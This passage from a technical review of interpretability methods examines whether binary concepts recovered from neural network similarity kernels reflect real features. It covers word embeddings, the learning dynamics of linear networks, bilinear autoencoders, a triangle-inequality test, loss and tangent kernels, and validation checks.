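In the example with nested concepts, thresholding at half the largest loading fails badly. The threshold is 0.43 in the first rotated column and 0.68 in the second, which produces the concepts {dog} and {sparrow}. These share no items, so they predict a similarity of 0 between dog and sparrow, whatever weights the concepts have. The true similarity is 1, which both the graded loadings and the concepts "animal" and "bird" reproduce exactly.

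Thresholding converts each loading to binary separately, after the program has settled on one of the graded solutions that fit equally well. Fitting binary concepts compares whole sets of memberships by how well they reproduce the kernel, so a change in one concept can offset a change in another. The additive clustering program MAPCLUS combined the two approaches by making graded entries binary during fitting, and graded loadings could be the starting point for a similar search.

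The loadings can show whether a threshold is reasonable. If a column represents a yes-or-no concept, its loadings should form two groups, one at zero, and any threshold between the groups gives the same members. The rotated columns for dogs and sparrows also contain two values each, but neither value is zero, so the columns may be mixtures. If the loadings are spread evenly, as they might be for size or brightness, every threshold gives a different concept and the data provide no reason to prefer one.

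## Whether the recovered concepts are features of the network

Binary concepts can fit a kernel exactly even if the network represents nothing in yes-or-no form, and later layers may not use the concepts. A good fit is stronger evidence that the concepts are features of the network if there was already reason to expect discrete structure. There is such a reason for word embeddings, because the statistics of text can produce discrete structure.

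### Binary attributes in text

Korchinski and colleagues' theory describes how often words occur near each other. Each word has d yes-or-no attributes, and M(i, j) is the rate at which words i and j occur together divided by the rate expected by chance. Each attribute multiplies M(i, j) by its own factor. In the simplest case, where half of all words have each attribute, the factor is 1 + s if the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where the strength s is between 0 and 1.

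Suppose s is 0.6 for "royal" and 0.2 for "female". King and queen agree on the first attribute and differ on the second, so M is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. King and woman differ on both, so M is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The whole table is a Kronecker product of d small tables, meaning each entry is the product of one entry from every small table.

Programs such as GloVe fit word vectors whose inner products approximate the logarithm of M. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so for king and queen, log 1.28 = log 1.6 + log 0.8. After centring, the table of logarithms is exactly the kernel of orthogonal binary concepts, with weights of 2 log((1 + s)/(1 − s)), or 2.77 for "royal" and 0.81 for "female". If an attribute is rarer, the logarithm also contains terms that depend on only one of the two words, but centring removes them. Linear analogies then hold exactly, whatever the strengths of the attributes.

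Without the logarithm, the example gives

M = 1 + 0.6 r rᵀ + 0.2 f fᵀ + 0.12 (r ⊙ f)(r ⊙ f)ᵀ

where the leading 1 stands for a table of ones, and r and f are the sign vectors for "royal" and "female". The last term is the split that puts man with queen, and its coefficient is 0.6 × 0.2. A kernel method applied to M would correctly report this split as part of the table, although it is not one of the attributes that generated the text. On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the logarithm did better than M itself on a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions, as the theory predicts.

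The theory starts by assuming that a word exists for every combination of attributes, but doesn't depend much on this. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise. Analogies still worked very well if the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. The theory leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy.

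This is a good reason to look for binary concepts in word embeddings, as Alleman and Fusi did, but success on analogies doesn't show that the attributes are binary. If attributes were graded and log M contained the product of two words' values on each attribute, the vectors would still be linear in the attributes and analogies would still hold.

### How a network learns two binary concepts

Networks with hidden layers also have to learn their representations, and they may learn binary concepts only partly. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve exactly for how a linear network with one hidden layer learns its representations. The items are red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. To measure how consistently the network represents shape, they subtract the average representation of red circles from that of red squares, do the same for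 the blue items, and take the cosine of the angle between the two differences. They call this cosine the *abstraction* of shape, and it is 1 if the differences are parallel.

The differences between the four classes come from three orthogonal splits, which are shape, colour and a third that puts red squares with blue circles. The third is the counterpart of {man, queen}. If ν is its weight divided by the weight of shape, then

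abstraction = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

Four equidistant classes have ν = 1 and an abstraction of 0. At the end of training, the hidden layer's ν is √(νₓν_y), where νₓ is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y is the ratio in the targets.

The choice of targets can therefore determine whether the concepts appear at all. Suppose the four classes are equidistant in the inputs. If the network outputs one yes-or-no answer for shape and another for colour, ν_y is 0 and the abstraction reaches 1. If it has a separate output for each of the four combinations, the targets are equidistant too, so ν is 1 and the abstraction is 0. With ν_y = 0.04, ν is 0.2 and the abstraction is 0.67. Kernel matching on this last network would return shape, colour and a third concept with a fifth of the weight of shape. The third concept would be a real part of the representation, produced by the inputs and targets.

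The recovered concepts also depend on how long the network has trained. If νₓν_y is below 1 and the abstraction starts below its final value, the abstraction rises above that value before falling back. With very small initial weights, it comes close to 1 and stays there for a time that grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the initial scale. A researcher who studies the network during this period might find two clean concepts, but would find three after much longer training.

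Extra layers bring the representation closer to the targets. For L hidden layers, and under the assumption that the layers share the learning equally, the final abstraction of the last hidden layer satisfies

arctanh α = (1/(L + 1)) arctanh αₓ + (L/(L + 1)) arctanh α_y

where αₓ and α_y are the abstraction of the inputs and the targets. If these are 0.2 and 0.8, one hidden layer reaches 0.57 and six reach 0.75.

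Nonlinear neurons weaken the result. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, two common kinds of nonlinearity never increase positive abstraction and generally reduce it. With ReLU neurons, which set negative values to zero, even perfectly separate targets give an abstraction of 1 only if νₓ is at most 1. Experiments with trained networks also suggest that nonlinearity reduces abstraction. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, they removed the nonlinearity from the block just before the activations they measured, which raised the abstraction of all 18 concepts they tested. Each concept was a difference between two languages across 80 word pairs. A classifier's accuracy on new examples also rose by about one percentage point on average.

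The theory assumes that the kernels of the inputs, the targets and the untrained network consist of orthogonal splits, so it explains how the balance between splits changes but not why concept directions should be orthogonal. Its items are also constructed to differ in two yes-or-no properties, an assumption that may not hold for the text a language model reads.

### Continuous and curved features

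Some features of language models clearly do not fit a yes-or-no description. The days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are a well-known case, and Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, searched for others automatically. Each feature in their autoencoder is the product of two weighted sums of the activations:

f(x) = (l·x)(r·x)

Weighted sums of such features can give any quadratic function of the activations, such as x₁² + x₂², which is constant on any circle centered at the origin. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the products of all pairs of activations instead of the activations. With 1,024 activations there are about a million pairwise products, but the training loss depends only on inner products that a computer can calculate without listing every pairwise product.

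To find curved features, Dooms and Gauderis passed the autoencoder's code through a narrower layer and so identified the features that work together. They combined each group of up to ten features into a single quadratic function and, from the autoencoder's weights alone, calculated the three directions in activation space that contribute most to it. They then plotted the 64,000 most strongly activating inputs out of 256,000 along these directions.

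They did this for layer 18 of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B and inspected about 50 candidates. Most concepts were mainly linear, but roughly half of the candidates also had some nonlinear structure. The first digits of years lay on a circle, and shades of meaning of "new" formed a triangle. Negation of verbs looked like an ordinary linear direction.

The figure of one half is weak evidence about features in general, because the method selected groups of features that interact, and Dooms and Gauderis judged the plots by eye. Autoencoders trained from different random starts were more than 99% similar, but this measure compares their complete reconstructions, not individual shapes. Dooms and Gauderis left it to future work to test whether changing a position on one of these shapes changes the model's behaviour.

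The fact that most of the concepts are linear is not evidence that they are binary either. A linear feature can have any strength, and in the plots of linear concepts, most inputs formed a cloud near zero while others spread out along a few directions. The plots would support binary concepts only if the inputs clustered around two points along the direction.

A more general objection is that a network need not be a sum of interpretable parts. Networks represent some things this way, as many examples of linear features show, but that doesn't mean they represent everything this way. A chess program may always move knights correctly through many small computations that work together, without any activation that represents the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A network may also have internal variables that match no property of the input, such as a counter for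 a repeated step. The kernel contains these variables if they affect the activations, but a researcher might see nothing in common among the items in the resulting group.

Even where a feature is discrete, a list of concepts can describe it at the wrong level. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions that combine by addition. An autoencoder with enough features can instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape. These also reconstruct the activations perfectly, and more sparsely, with one active feature per item instead of two. Kernel matching with orthogonal directions avoids this particular mistake, because nine separate concepts of equal weight would put all the items at equal distances, whereas in the kernel a red square is closer to a red circle than to a blue circle.

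### The triangle inequality

One test can rule out orthogonal binary concepts before any search for them. With such concepts, squared distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so the squared distance between two items is at most the sum of their squared distances to any third item. This holds because a concept that separates the two must also separate the third from one of them. Equivalently, no three items form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees.

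Three evenly spaced points on a straight line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, and they fail because 4 is more than 1 + 1. If the path through the points turns a right angle at the middle one, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, and the points pass. The four possible combinations of data and result all occur:

| Three items | What generated them | Squared distances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
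| Points on a straight line | a continuous variable | 1, 1, 4 | fail |
| Points on a path with a right angle | a continuous variable | 1, 1, 2 | pass |
| Man, king, queen; directions at 90 degrees | two binary concepts | 4, 1, 5 | pass |
| Man, king, queen; directions at 60 degrees | two binary concepts | 4, 1, 7 | fail |

Failing the test rules out orthogonal binary concepts, but the cause may be non-orthogonal directions, concepts that vary in strength, or a continuous variable. Passing the test does not rule out any of these possibilities.

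On the path with the right angle, two concepts, each with weight 1, fit the distances exactly. The first applies to every point after the start and the second only to the last point. They are thresholds on a continuous variable, like "larger than a mouse" and "larger than a dog". Thresholds also fit a longer path exactly if every step is at right angles to all earlier ones, as it would be if one more neuron switched on at each step, because the squared distance between two points is then the number of steps between them.

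Uniqueness does not help in this case. Distances along a path are a special case of the tree distances that Deza and Laurent proved to be rigid, so the thresholds are the only orthogonal binary concepts that fit. A method could find them on every run, with no error and a proof of uniqueness, even though the items differ only in size.

Adding more items can reveal the continuous variable. If the path runs straight from the first point to the second, an item halfway between them gives squared distances of 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which fail because the first two add up to less than the third. On any smooth curve, points that are close enough together lie almost on a straight line and fail in the same way. The seven days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, are close enough to fail, since neighbouring days have a squared distance of 0.75 and days two apart have 2.45, which is more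 than twice 0.75. The four seasons on the same circle would form a square and pass, and two binary concepts would fit them perfectly.

Noise makes the test easier to pass. Suppose each item also has its own component, with squared length 1 and at right angles to everything else. This adds 2 to every squared distance, so the squared distances between the three points on the straight line become 3, 3 and 6, and the points just pass. Activations for single words in context probably contain many such components. Averaging each word's activations over many contexts shrinks these components and makes the test stricter.

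A nonlinear similarity can also make points that fail the test appear to pass it. For the three points on the line, the exponential similarity that Mahner and colleagues used for CLIP gives 0.04 for neighbours and almost 0 for the two ends. Treating these similarities as inner products gives squared distances of 1.91, 1.91 and 2.00, which easily pass the test. The test therefore has to use the ordinary distances between activations.

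1,000 items form about 166 million sets of three, which a computer can check quickly. But with so many items, some sets of points pass every check and still have no exact fit.

### Whether similarity reflects use

Activation similarity measures what is in a layer, but the rest of the network may use only some of it. In the two-neuron layer for man, king, woman and queen, the first neuron carries "royal" and the second "female". Suppose the next layer reads only the second neuron and multiplies it by 10. Its output depends entirely on "female", even though "royal" has four times the weight in the kernel. Two recent methods build kernels that depend more directly on what the network does.

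Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compare inputs by how their losses respond to small changes in the network's weights. Starting from the trained network, they sample many slightly different sets of weights that keep the overall loss low, and record each input's loss under each set. The similarity of two inputs is the covariance of their losses. If three sets of weights give one input losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 and another input losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the losses rise and fall together and the covariance is 0.02. A third input with losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 has a covariance of 0 with the first.

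In theory, inputs that rely on separate, independent sets of weights have a covariance of zero. Adam and colleagues tested this on a small network that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with different input symbols for the two tasks. Among 10,000 inputs, covariances between the tasks were close to zero and those within a task were much larger. A map of the kernel contained one cluster for addition, one for division and a small one for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero. The theory predicts this result if the network uses separate weights for the two tasks, but nobody has established that it does.

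They also applied the method to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. The kernel separated animals from objects and divided the animals into groups such as dogs, birds and insects. These groups roughly match WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its categories. The untrained network's kernel had no clear structure, so the groups come from training. Many of the most similar pairs of photographs shared a colour, a texture or a layout instead of a category.

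The loss kernel could in principle have the same form as a kernel of binary concepts. Suppose each input's loss were a sum of independently varying contributions from the mechanisms it uses, and each mechanism contributed equally to every input that uses it. The covariance between two inputs' losses would then be the total variance of the mechanisms they share, and the kernel would be S diag(w) Sᵀ, with mechanisms in place of concepts. Equal contribution is a strong assumption. Adam and colleagues made maps of the kernel but did not factorise it, so their results contain no binary assignments. They describe the kernel as measuring correlation, not causation, and regard its relation to activation similarity as an open question.

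The *empirical neural tangent kernel* uses gradients instead of random changes. For each input, one lists how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the network's output. The similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their lists. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the kernel's eigenvectors match features in two small networks whose features are known.

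One of them, a standard toy model of superposition, has to rebuild 50 features from 10 or 40 hidden neurons. In each input, a feature is either absent or has a random strength between 0 and 1. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 50th, and the leading eigenvectors matched the 50 features almost one to one. But this match depended on a setting that controls how much weight the more important features get. The value derived from the theory revealed mainly the important features, and Lin obtained the full match by trying lower values.

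The other network learned addition modulo 29. It represented each number by waves such as cos(2πka/29), where a is the number and k the frequency. The kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. The first group contained the waves for the two numbers to be added, but each eigenvector mixed several of them. To separate the waves, Lin had to assume that neighbouring numbers have similar values, an assumption that came from outside the kernel. The second group contained waves for the sum and the difference, and it appeared in training when the network suddenly began to solve new problems.

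The first group was present before training because it follows from how the inputs encode numbers. Structure in a tangent kernel is therefore not always learned, and telling whether it was requires a comparison with the untrained network.

Binary concepts would also clearly be wrong for the modular network. Each of its cosine waves takes 15 different values over the 29 numbers. A binary decomposition could fit the waves closely by using enough groups of numbers, but the network adds using the waves themselves.

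The tangent kernel is closely related to activation similarity. A small change to a last-layer weight changes the output in proportion to the activation that the weight multiplies, so the last layer's part of the kernel is the inner product of the last hidden layer's activations. In the example where the next layer ignores "royal", the concept would still contribute to this part, since a small change in the weights could bring it into use. The tangent kernel therefore measures what a change in the weights could affect, so establishing what the trained network uses now requires intervening on the activations.

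### Checks on a claimed concept

A claim to have discovered binary concepts in a network needs at least four checks, and the published studies have carried them out unevenly.

Different random starts should recover the same concepts, apart from their order and negation. Mahner and colleagues found high agreement for graded dimensions, while Iacus and Qi warn that their complete binary codes depend partly on the start. The same error can appear in every restart, so it is better to change the items or retrain the network as well. Lin reports similar results for modular addition with five random seeds and three other choices of modulus.

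**Held-out items.** Leaving out whole items is a stronger test than hiding single similarities, because the rest of the table may determine a single missing value. Suppose a method recovers 45 concepts from 900 items. A researcher can choose a new item's 45 yes-or-no memberships using its similarities to half of the 900 items, then use those memberships to predict its similarities to the other half. If graded memberships predict much better than yes-or-no ones, the concepts are probably thresholds on something continuous. The new items should include intermediate cases, such as animals between a dog and an elephant in size.

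Mahner and colleagues predicted new human choices, but these concerned the same photographs. Binary autoencoders can assign concepts to new text directly, and their interpretability scores come from passages withheld from the explaining model. Those scores measure how well a description fits a feature, not whether the feature is binary. Yang and colleagues tested classifiers on examples from a context not used in training, but they had named the concepts in advance.

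The same program, with the same penalties, should also be run on artificial data that contain no binary concepts. Such data could be made by drawing the items' coordinates from normal distributions with the same variance along each principal axis as the original data. Splitting a normal distribution at its mean accounts for 64% of its variance, so a concept that explains 64% of the variance along its direction is no better than an arbitrary cut. A program that can choose among many directions will exceed 64% by luck, and running it on the artificial data shows by how much. Data that lie on circles or other curves would make a useful second comparison.

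Some of the published simulations contain continuous data, though they were designed to answer other questions. Mahner and colleagues included graded dimensions to test whether their method could detect them. Luther and Seung trained their network on points along two curves, and it produced selective responses of the kind this check should catch.

Subtracting a concept's direction from the network's activations tests whether the network uses that concept. If it uses "royal", subtracting that direction from the activations for "king" should make the later layers process the word more like "man". Predictions that depend on sex should stay the same, and subtracting a random direction of equal length should have less effect. This test requires running the network with the changed activations, so a similarity table alone is not enough.

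Quirke and colleagues tested the complete code by putting reconstructed activations back into a language model. An individual concept could therefore be wrong or unused without much effect on the result. Yang and colleagues changed a network's nonlinearity, and Adam and colleagues changed its weights, but neither moved the activations along a single recovered direction.

Intervention can also help distinguish binary from graded features. A researcher can subtract a quarter, a half and three quarters of the direction. If the output changes steadily, the later layers respond to degrees of royalty, whatever the concept matrix contains. A sudden switch at one point would fit a yes-or-no concept better. However, activations halfway between king and man may never occur in normal use, in which case the network's response to them may matter little.
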